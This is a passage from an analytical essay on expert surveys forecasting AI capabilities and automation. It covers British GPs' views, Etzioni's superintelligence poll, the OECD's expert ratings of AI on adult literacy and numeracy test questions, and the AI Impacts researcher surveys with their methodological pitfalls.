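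The five-year estimates came due between September 2025 and June 2026. The figures for cooking and for ironing and folding look too high, given how slowly robot hands have improved by Brooks's account. Shopping is harder to judge, because the experts had to count any use of AI as automation, and an app that suggests a weekly order could save some shopping time. Ordinary time-use surveys can't settle such cases, because they don't measure how long people would spend on chores if they bought every machine available.

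### Six tasks of a family doctor

*Computerization and the future of primary care* (Blease, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) reports a June 2018 survey of British general practitioners (GPs) about their own work. The survey invited 1,474 randomly chosen members of an online network for doctors, and 720 replied. For each of six tasks, the GPs judged how likely it was that future technology could "fully replace and not merely aid" doctors, doing the task at least as well as the average GP. The options were "extremely unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "extremely likely", with no "don't know".

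Only GPs who chose one of the two "likely" answers then said when they expected replacement. The published shares for each period therefore leave out GPs who thought it unlikely at any time. The last column of the table includes them, on the assumption that they didn't expect replacement within ten years.

| Task | Likely at some time | Within 10 years, among those who said likely | Within 10 years, among all 720 GPs |
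|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Prognosis | 53% | 49% | 26% |
| Personalised treatment plans | 39% | 57% | 22% |
| Referral to other professionals | 38% | 58% | 22% |
| Diagnosis | 32% | 35% | 11% |
| Empathic care | 6% | 28% | 2% |

Documentation is the easiest of the six tasks to compare with later evidence. The Dutch and Imperial studies of hospital letters suggest that AI can now match an average doctor at some medical paperwork. But the GPs were also asked to judge whether AI would fully replace doctors at the task, and clinicians at the Dutch hospital still check every draft. The 197 GPs who expected full replacement within four years, by June 2022, were too early. Another 261 chose five to ten years, which runs until June 2028.

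For the other tasks, the newest evidence is about how doctors use AI. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 1,004 British GPs in January 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (2026). Just over half used generative AI in their clinical work, up from a quarter a year earlier. Among the users, 51% used it to write letters, 41% to take notes during consultations, 28% to suggest possible conditions and 27% to look at treatment options. The survey also found that 31% used it for referrals, which could mean deciding whether to refer a patient or only writing up the decision.

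These figures don't refute the two-thirds of GPs who doubted in 2018 that machines could ever replace them in diagnosis. The 2018 question excluded machines that only help doctors, and a doctor who asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses is getting help. The survey of AI use also didn't check whether the suggestions were right, though doctors who now use AI for diagnosis evidently find it of some use. It didn't list prognosis or empathic care among the uses.

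GPs' expectations have changed less than their habits. In 2026, 89% of those who answered a question about the next ten years picked documentation as one of the skills AI could affect most, and 6% picked empathy. Only physical examination, which the 2018 survey had left out, ranked lower. In 2018 documentation had also ranked first of the six tasks, and empathic care last. Diagnosis had moved ahead of referral by 2026 (48% against 42%), although being affected by AI means much less than being replaced by it. Over the next 20 years, 59% expected AI to reshape the job while GPs remained central, and 3% expected it largely to replace them. The respondents volunteered through the same doctors' network, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than most GPs.

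Health workers seem to be more cautious than AI experts about how far health work can be automated. Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019), in *Towards better healthcare*, asked 150 health workers what technology could already automate, offering the same four answers that Duckworth and colleagues had offered AI experts. Statistical models of the responses estimated an average score for health work of 2.26 out of 4 among health workers and 2.54 among AI experts. For operating on patients, the scores were 2.10 and 3.05. A 3 means that machines could do most of the task, so the health workers were surely closer to the truth about surgery.

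Activities that respondents wanted a machine to take over also tended to get higher scores for what a machine could do, with a correlation of 0.29. The correlation is weak, but it fits the suspicion from the Japanese survey that people's wishes affect their judgements of feasibility.

### "More than 25 years" or "never"

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had relied on poor surveys in his book *Superintelligence*. In March 2016 he had AAAI, the field's main American association, send one question to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. The question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks, according to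 Walsh. The percentages below come from *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded, as BioEdge reported, that 92% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article presented this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity.

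Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", yet he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. The poll hadn't asked about danger. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that people worry about climate change over periods longer than 25 years, and that Etzioni could just as well have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

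Their objection is convincing. Without a probability, "more than 25 years" can mean that superintelligence is very unlikely before 2041 or merely that a later date is more likely. Suppose the 20 Fellows who chose "never" gave it no chance by 2041, and the six who chose 10 to 25 years gave it 80%. If the other 54 each gave it 2%, the average would be about 7%. If they each gave it 20%, the average would be about 20%, but the poll's results would be the same. Etzioni could conclude from the poll that few Fellows thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within 25 years, but not how many saw a serious chance of it.

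In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that people should judge the risk from data but didn't answer the point about the 25 years.

According to a forum post titled *new article from oren etzioni*, he later listed warning signs that general AI was coming soon, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Such signs are easier to check than a prediction about a distant date because people can look for them along the way, but the dispute over Waymo's remote helpers shows that people would first have to agree on what "fully" means.

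The poll's first period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, as all 80 Fellows had expected. The other three answers are quite different predictions.

| Answer in March 2016 | What would prove it wrong | When anyone could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10–25 years | Arrival before March 2026, or no arrival by March 2041 | On arrival, if it falls in that period |
| In more than 25 years | Arrival before March 2041 | On arrival, at any later date |
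| Never | Arrival at any time | At no time |

A Fellow who chose "more than 25 years" predicted that superintelligence would come, but not before 2041. An earlier arrival would prove the date wrong, but the prediction that it will come at all can't be proved wrong by waiting, because it has no deadline. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to tick the same box as someone who expected it in the year 3000.

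The number of people who say "never" may depend partly on whether a survey offers it as an answer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues let respondents type any number of years and counted anything above 5,000 as "never", which some respondents confirmed in comments was what they meant. Only 15 of the 164 gave such an answer to any question, compared with a quarter of Etzioni's Fellows. The two surveys also asked about different events, so the difference can't all be attributed to the answer format. All 15 said AI would never do 99% of human tasks, but only five said it would never do half. Most of the 15 therefore doubted that AI would ever do nearly all human tasks, but may still have expected it to do many of them.

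The survey of GPs did not offer "never" as an answer. Asked whether technology would provide empathic care as well as the average GP, 69% answered "extremely unlikely" and 25% "unlikely". Blease and colleagues nevertheless wrote that this 94% believed technology "would never" do so. A GP who gives something a one-in-five chance can call it unlikely without ruling it out.

Walsh asked experts for the dates by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The possible answers included both "after 2100" and "never", which separates experts who expect a long wait from those who think it will never happen. But "after 2100" doesn't specify a year. The AI experts' median for a 90% chance was 2109, later than any year on the list, and Walsh doesn't explain what year he assigned to "after 2100".

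Dafoe and Russell gave an example of how quickly an expert's dismissal can go out of date. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

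## The OECD's use of adult literacy and numeracy tests

Many of the disputes about these surveys arose because experts had to imagine the task for themselves, and phrases such as "empathic care" and "90% of human tasks" can be interpreted in many ways. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, tried to avoid this problem by showing computer scientists questions from an adult literacy and numeracy test and asking whether AI could answer each one.

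The test is part of PIAAC, the international survey from which Arntz and colleagues took their data on what people do at work. It measures how well people aged 16 to 65 handle everyday texts and numbers. A literacy question might involve finding a fact in a job advert or an email, and a numeracy question might involve a household budget or a newspaper graph. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took part between 2011 and 2018, so the OECD knows how hard each question is for people.

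According to the OECD's *Setting the stage*, a real test question gives every expert the same precise task to rate. The OECD can also compare the ratings with people's scores and repeat the exercise years later. But an AI system may do well on a test and then fail at slightly different tasks. Tests written for people also rely on abilities that AI may lack. One numeracy question requires counting packaged bottles in a picture, which most adults find easy. The experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging hides much of each bottle, which makes the bottles hard for a machine to recognise, although counting them is trivial.

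### A year and a million dollars

In 2016 the OECD convened 11 computer scientists for a two-day meeting. For each question they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and three of them also gave answers for 2026. Elliott (2017), in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, reported that the exercise focused on techniques that researchers had demonstrated but few workplaces used. The ratings therefore reflect technical feasibility more than adoption.

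The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with 11 experts, six of them from the first round. The new survey covered 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions and asked, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" The experts could choose 0% (a firm "no"), 25%, 50% ("maybe"), 75% or 100% (a firm "yes"), or say that they didn't know. This time all the experts also gave ratings for 2026. The OECD preferred a five-year forecast to a ten-year one because researchers regularly have to say in grant applications what they will achieve in three to five years.

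Nobody had a reason to build an AI system to take PIAAC, so the OECD had to decide how much development work the experts could assume. In both rounds, the experts considered only "current" techniques, meaning ones that the research literature already described well. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* explains that they were to imagine a research team spending one year and $1 million adapting these techniques to the test. In 2021, they had to imagine two systems, one for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions.

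A rule like this is better than leaving each expert to choose a budget, as happens when a survey asks only about "today's AI". But it makes the rating partly a forecast. The experts also disagreed about the limit. Some of the optimists said more than $10 million would be enough to master the literacy test. The pessimists replied that money wasn't the problem, because a general system for reading would need major technical advances.

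The 2021 round followed the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and Lehdonvirta and colleagues used to study housework. In its classic form, experts answer anonymously, receive feedback, and answer again until the group agrees. Anonymity should stop a forceful or famous person from swaying the others. The feedback lets experts learn from one another, which matters in AI because one may know of a system that the others don't.

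The OECD allowed more discussion than this. The experts had two weeks to complete the survey and a mailing list for questions and comments. Ten days later they met online for four hours to discuss the questions they had disagreed on most. Each expert had a handout showing their own ratings beside the group's average. They could then change their survey answers.

None of the 11 experts changed any answers, whereas most of those in the housework study had changed at least some. The OECD doesn't explain the difference, but the meeting showed that the experts had pictured different kinds of machine. Learning that a colleague had answered a different question gave them no reason to change their own answers.

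### Reading: from 55% to 80%

To turn the ratings into a score, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes". If more than half of the experts who gave a definite answer said "yes", it labelled the question as one that AI could answer. AI's score is the percentage of questions with that label, excluding those on which the experts tied. The OECD recalculated the 2016 results the same way. The table combines figures from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* and *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*.

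| Difficulty of literacy question | Number of questions | AI, rated in 2016 | AI, rated in 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| All | 57 | 55% | 80% | 50% |

The easiest questions use short texts and often repeat the wording of the answer. The hardest use long or multiple texts, require inferences, and contain misleading information. The experts rated AI at 94% on questions about finding information, 71% on connecting parts of a text, and 44% on judging a text's claims or relevance. People also find the judging questions hardest, but the gap is smaller, with an average adult scoring 57% on finding information and 37% on judging a text.

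The columns for AI and adults measure different things. An average adult gets about half the questions right. The 80% for AI is the share of questions that most of the experts who took a position thought a machine could answer correctly, because no machine took the test for this study.

The figure for the hardest questions is especially unreliable. Experts tied on two of the 12, and most thought AI could answer seven of the other ten. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, only seven questions qualified, and AI's score rose to 86% (six of seven). The stricter rule raised the score because it excluded two questions that most experts thought AI couldn't answer and only one that most thought it could.

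A change of experts is unlikely to explain the rise from 55% to 80%, since the six people who took part in both rounds rated AI at 48% in 2016 and 85% in 2021. The statistical test is less convincing, because the OECD calls the rise in the full groups' average ratings significant at p = 0.08, which misses the usual limit of 0.05. A better reason to believe in the improvement is that large language models arrived in 2018 and quickly raised scores on other reading tests.

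### What to do with a "maybe"

A fifth of the literacy ratings in 2021 were "maybe" or "don't know". About 40% of the questions (23 of 57) received at least three such answers, and the share was similar in 2016. The OECD left these answers out of its main results, but it also tried counting each "maybe" as half a "yes", because some experts had used it to mean a hesitant yes.

Suppose that four of 11 experts answer "yes" to a question, five answer "no" and two answer "maybe". If the OECD ignores the "maybes", "no" wins by five votes to four, and the question counts against AI. If it counts each "maybe" as half a "yes", each side has five votes out of 11. Neither has a majority, so the OECD leaves the question out of the results.

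Now suppose the test has ten questions, and AI passes seven and fails three, including this one. Its score is 70%. Dropping the disputed question raises the score to 78% (seven out of nine), although no expert has changed her mind.

The half-vote can only help AI. With $y$ experts answering "yes", $n$ "no" and $m$ "maybe", the share of "yes" votes is

$$\frac{y + m/2}{y + n + m}$$

This is more than half exactly when $y > n$, which is also when "yes" wins without the "maybes". Counting the "maybes" therefore never turns a "no" into a "yes", but it can remove a "no" from the results. In scores that also give less weight to answers of 25% and 75%, counting the "maybes" raises literacy from 81% to 83% and numeracy from 67% to 73%, according to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*.

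A bigger weakness of majority voting is that one expert can reverse the result. If six of 11 experts said "yes" to every question, AI would score 100%. If one of those six switched to "no" on every question, AI would score 0%, although the share saying "yes" would have fallen only from 55% to 45%. Elliott's original report averaged the ratings instead, which avoids such jumps. But an average of 50% can mean either that all the experts are unsure or that half are certain AI can answer the question and half are certain it can't. With either method, readers need to see how the experts' answers were spread.

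### Did AI get worse at arithmetic?

AI's numeracy score fell from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in 2021. The 2021 figure is based on answers from 15 experts, including four specialists whom the OECD added in 2022. The fall must come from the way the experts answered, since nobody suggests that AI became worse at handling numbers.

The experts' average ratings in numeracy covered almost the whole scale. Five of the 15 experts gave AI an average rating between 0% and 20%, and four gave it one between 80% and 100%. On a typical numeracy question, only 62% of those with a definite opinion were in the majority, compared with 78% in literacy, and a single vote often decided the result. The experts reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions.

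The experts also rated AI slightly worse on the easiest questions (67%) than on the next level up (75%), whereas people do best on the easiest. Their rating fell to 63% at Level 3 and 40% at the top level, or two of its five questions.

The table gives the average rating of AI in numeracy from each person who took part in both rounds. These ratings show where some of the trouble came from.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
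|---|---|---|
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |

Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, told the group that in 2021 he had pictured a more general system, one that could handle such tasks as flexibly as a person. His numeracy rating fell for this reason, not because he thought AI had become less capable. His literacy rating fell for the same reason, and he was the only one of the six whose did. The average numeracy rating for all six rose from 58% to 67%. Without Rus, it rose from 56% to 80%, so his reading of the instructions hides most of the change.

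The other experts disagreed in the same way. In one question, test-takers see a saleswoman's logbook and work out what she can claim for her last trip, which is the number of miles times a rate, plus a fixed daily amount. Some experts rated AI highly on this question because they thought a system could solve it if trained on enough similar tables. Others agreed but gave low ratings because they doubted that anyone could combine solutions to all the numeracy questions in a single system.

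The instructions asked experts to consider one system for the whole test, so those who judged each question separately weren't strictly following them. But one optimist described a design that would follow them, with a separate tool for each type of question and a program that sends each question to the right tool. He conceded that small changes to the questions could break it. An expert who gave middling ratings preferred to engineer components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some who gave low ratings had in mind a single model trained on many kinds of task and data together, which was still at an early stage.

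Both camps seem to have agreed that a collection of narrow tools could pass the test and that machines did not yet have general mathematical ability. They disagreed about whether they were rating the tools or the general ability, like the engineer and the doctor who give opposite answers about hospital letters. The real test questions specified the task but not the kind of machine that should do it.

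The "don't know" option did little to reveal this. Only 12% of the numeracy ratings were "maybe" or "don't know", a smaller share than in literacy, even though the experts disagreed much more about numeracy. An expert who has misunderstood a question, or understood it differently from the others, can still be sure of her answer.

### Four specialists and a moving target

The OECD tried to fix the numeracy exercise with better instructions. It gave experts nine sample questions and a fuller description of the skills in the test, and asked them to describe one system for the whole test before rating it. Members of the original group had also suggested replacing the $1 million limit with the budget of a major commercial AI project.

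In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions under the new instructions. One was Dan Hendrycks, whose MATH benchmark had come out the year before. They found the instructions clear and had no trouble with the idea of a single system, but they disagreed in their ratings. One gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones, and the other two were in between.

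This time the ratings differed because the specialists treated the year of preparation differently. AI had advanced quickly in mathematics since the first group answered in late 2021. The three specialists with middle or high ratings thought a team could get a system through the test in less than a year. The one with the lowest ratings also expected AI to pass within a year, but he rated the existing techniques, which could not yet pass.

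The OECD concluded that its instructions, which allowed for a year of work on a system, needed a shorter period. The technology changes so fast that specialists asked what AI can do now have to forecast if they must allow for a year of work. ChatGPT, for example, came out two months after they gave their ratings. A shorter period would help, but some allowance has to remain, since a ready-made system may fail only because nobody has adapted it to the format of the test.

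### The forecasts for 2026

The two rounds produced very different forecasts for 2026. Three of the 2016 experts, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, made the first, and all 11 of the 2021 experts made the second.

| Share of questions AI could answer in 2026 | Three experts in 2016 | Eleven experts in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 100% |
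| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 40% | 100% |

Each of the four specialists gave a single rating for how AI would do on the whole numeracy test in five years, and most of them also expected it to pass.

The 2021 forecast looks much closer to the truth, especially for the hardest numeracy questions, which require ordinary adults to combine several steps or find the relevant numbers in a long text. In 2026 an AI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős, and Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts at Mercor's accounting tasks. In reading, GPT-4o could already summarise hospital notes about as well as doctors, apart from some omissions.

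This evidence is indirect, because none of it comes from PIAAC questions. Success at hard problems doesn't guarantee success at easy ones, as the packaged bottles example shows, so AI could fail a few questions that most adults get right. It seems safe to say that AI in 2026 can answer nearly all of the test, but "100%" is a stronger claim.

A tester could check the experts' ratings directly by giving a current model all 113 questions as people see them, with the pictures and the instructions to click or highlight an answer. The OECD has published each expert's ratings for 2026, so the tester could then treat the percentages as probabilities and calculate each expert's Brier score. A correct answer would show that AI can do the question, but a wrong one would be weaker evidence that it can't, because the experts were allowed to imagine a year of extra work on the system.

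The second group had to look five years ahead instead of ten, and they had already seen large language models. The group also included all three of the earlier forecasters. So it would be unfair to conclude that the second group were better forecasters.

The 2016 forecast for numeracy was low partly because the three experts who gave it, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, were the most sceptical of the 11 about AI's numeracy at the time. Their forecast for the hardest questions in 2026 was 40%, well below the roughly 75% that the full group thought AI could already manage in 2016. Plotting the two figures together would show AI getting worse over ten years, but only because fewer experts gave the forecast.

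The 100% from 2021 is also weaker than it looks, because it means only that most of the experts with a definite view chose 75% or 100% on each question counted. The result could have been the same even if every expert had some doubts about every question.

### From test questions to hairdressing

Since jobs involve much more than reading and arithmetic, the OECD next tried practical exams that certify workers. For the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, 12 experts rated 13 tasks from German and American exams in July 2022. The tasks came from six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology, metalwork and office management. These exams describe tasks in more detail than the one-line entries in O*NET, which AI experts have rated in other studies.

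The experts' average confidence that AI or a robot could do a whole task ranged from 10% to 92%. Written questions for dental assistants scored high, and tasks that need skilled hands or advanced reasoning scored low. Most experts thought machines could do four of the tasks and could not do five others, and they were split on the remaining four. The OECD says the group reached "full consensus" on the first nine, but its rule required only seven of the 12 experts to agree.

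Longer descriptions tended to get lower ratings. The experts gave 19% to a chemical hair wave, which had a long description, and 35% to a manicure, which had a short one. The wave may actually be harder, since it involves chemicals near someone's head. But a short description can also make a task look simple by leaving out the difficult parts. The description of one task, making a 3D computer model of an object, didn't specify the object. Some experts searched the internet to find out what such work usually involves.

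The OECD tried again that September with videos and fuller descriptions of the work. It also asked the experts to rate AI on each ability a task required, using a list of 18 abilities from the consultancy McKinsey. The experts found the categories unclear and the scale confusing, particularly where it compared AI with people. The practical exams were closer to real jobs than the PIAAC questions were, but rating AI on them again involved much of the guesswork that the PIAAC questions had reduced.

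The OECD's project has since also begun to use direct tests of AI. For PISA, its test of 15-year-olds, the OECD compared experts' ratings on the science questions with the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Direct tests avoid disputes about hypothetical systems, but they exist mainly for tasks that AI researchers are already working on, so the OECD still uses experts to assess other tasks.

In 2025 the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which combine both kinds of evidence, after consulting more than 50 experts. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* lists nine areas: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including awareness of one's own thinking), knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. The indicators rate AI from level 1 to level 5 in each area. Level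 1 covers tasks that people widely regard as solved, and level 5 means matching humans in real-world conditions.

Five levels are much coarser than ratings of 113 separate questions, but they cover physical and social abilities that PIAAC leaves out. They describe only existing systems, and the OECD does not use them to predict when AI will reach the next level.

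## The AI Impacts surveys and their milestones

The OECD asked a dozen or so experts to rate exact test questions, while the best-known surveys of AI forecasts ask far more people about much looser descriptions. AI Impacts, the group that summarised Etzioni's poll, asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do things such as fold laundry, write a bestselling story or carry out every human job. The answers are probabilities and dates, so people can score them as the dates pass, and the oldest answers are now ten years old.

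### Who answered

| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same conferences in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors in 2022 at five conferences, including those two, and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |

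*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the later ones. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts promised the fourth survey's results "soon" in its *FAQ*, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

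Researchers who worry about the future of AI might be more willing than others to fill in such a survey, which would skew the answers. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague. They also paid respondents $50, because a paid pilot group had replied more often than an unpaid one. They then compared random samples of people who had and hadn't replied. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied less often than others. The citation gap probably matters little for the predicted dates, since citation counts had no significant effect on them. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people at everything. In this respect the sample is better than that of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which included many attendees of a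 conference on human-level AI.

Where respondents had studied made a larger difference. In 2016, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia put the chance of machines doing every task at 50% within 30 years, while those with one from North America put it at 50% within 74 years. By 2023, the gap between Asia and everywhere else had shrunk to 11 years. The two groups in 2016 published at the same conferences, so technical knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the 44-year difference.

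### What a leading lab could do within a year

For the narrower tasks, respondents estimated when each would become "feasible". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped labs could build a system to do it within a year, even if no lab would want to.

This standard is generous, because a leading AI lab can spend far more than the $1 million that the OECD's experts could assume, along with a year of work. The definition also makes each date earlier, since a task a lab first manages in December 2026 may have been feasible since December 2025. A scorer who finds no working system can't be sure a forecast was wrong, because perhaps no lab tried to build one.

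Two broader questions covered all human work. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" arrives when people could build machines to do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

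It isn't clear how closely people read these definitions. Walsh's survey set an easier target, since it asked only about most professions. Yet his AI experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2061, later than the 2057 that machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey gave for the harder target.

### From three points to one date

In 2023 each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task, while some tasks in 2016 had as few as 24. Every estimate consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years for each. The other half saw periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and filled in the probability for each.

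Grace and colleagues turned each person's three points into a curve showing how likely that person thought it was, for any later date, that the task would be feasible by then. They used the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at 0 on the day of the survey and climbs towards 1:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since the survey, $k$ sets the shape of the curve, and $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. $\Gamma(k)$ only scales the result so that the curve ends at 1. A computer searches for the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to the three points. The survey's overall curve is the average of all respondents' curves, and the headline year is when that average reaches 50%.

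Suppose three respondents give a task a 90%, 40% and 5% chance of being feasible by 2040. The average is 45%, so the headline year is slightly later than 2040, although only the second respondent's estimate is close to 45%. If a quarter of respondents say "never", the average can't rise above 75%, so the survey can't give a year by which the chance is 80%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues treated "never" as 100 million years, which has practically the same effect.

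*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines these steps. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The overall results barely changed, however, when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly.

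The averaging matters more because it hides disagreement. On the question about all occupations, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so their average describes a moderate opinion that few respondents held. Around 200 respondents also struggled with the format and gave probabilities that fell as the period grew longer, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

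### Sixteen tasks or 28

People tend to give later forecasts when the survey gives them fixed years and asks for probabilities than when it gives them fixed probabilities and asks for years. The two ways of asking are logically equivalent. Someone who gives a task a 50% chance within ten years should answer "ten years" if the survey supplies the 50%, and "50%" if it supplies the ten years.

According to Grace (2017), the median respondent in 2016 thought AI would more likely than not be able to do 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years in the version of the question where people filled in the years, and 16 in the other version. The averaged curves, which combine both halves of the sample, gave 20.

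The medians that Levermore (2023) tabulated show how easily such a count can change. Of the 28 tasks, 15 had a median of exactly ten years. If those medians had been eleven years, the count would have been 13. Ten is a convenient round number for something that seems neither close nor remote, and Grace happened to use it as the cutoff.

One task was to compose a song good enough to reach the American top 40. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of this gave a median answer of ten, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Asking for probabilities doesn't always produce later forecasts. Of the ten tasks Levermore checked, it did so for five, made no difference for three and produced earlier forecasts for two. But the gap was large for the biggest question, when machines will be able to do every task. In 2023, the date for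 a 50% chance of that was 17 years away in one version of the question and 34 in the other.

Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. A simpler survey that offers "now", "soon" and "not for 5 to 20 years" resembles the version with fixed years, because it asks experts to judge what is likely within given periods. It will probably make them look more cautious than asking them for a date would.

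### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see what part of any occupation people could still do better. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for all tasks, or earlier. Instead, it was about 70 years later in 2023 and more than 60 years later in every survey. Even the 2023 forecasts for two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, were later than the forecast for all tasks.

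Separate random groups answered the two questions, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, offers several explanations for the difference without choosing between them. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They may also have taken the automation of an occupation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

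Sarma and colleagues make that last mistake when they describe the question about occupations as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents were told the opposite. If professional analysts can misread the question, some of the 774 researchers who answered it probably did too.

The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the word "task". Computer and mathematical work was the most common type of job they named, with 91 answers. Three years later, mathematics and programming are among the fields where AI has advanced fastest.

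A third question, which used neither word, asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for all tasks, but areas such as speech recognition don't together cover everything people do at work.

### A range instead of a year

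Most readers hear only the earlier date, the one for tasks, as the opinion of AI researchers, although the date for occupations is an equally prominent result of the same survey. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations.

He recommends combining the two questions with equal weight and reporting two points on the curve. His analysis, which uses the median respondent at each date instead of the average, gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quoted "between 2048 and 2103" than any single year.

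The case for reporting a range is convincing because the experts' opinions vary so widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, and with so many respondents it is bound to be narrow. A careless reader could mistake it for agreement among the experts.

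Combining the two questions is harder to defend, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident about it. If half the respondents misread the question about occupations as one about adoption, including their answers won't improve the estimate of feasibility. Giving both ranges would be safer. With the original averaging, the period between a 20% and an 80% chance runs from 2031 to 2110 for tasks and from 2051 to 2843 for occupations. The occupation range mostly reflects how many people chose very distant dates or said "never".

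Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous, the forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers surveyed may have learned something about AI in general that didn't apply to the narrower tasks, but they may also have been responding to the excitement about ChatGPT.

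### Scoring the forecasts of 2016

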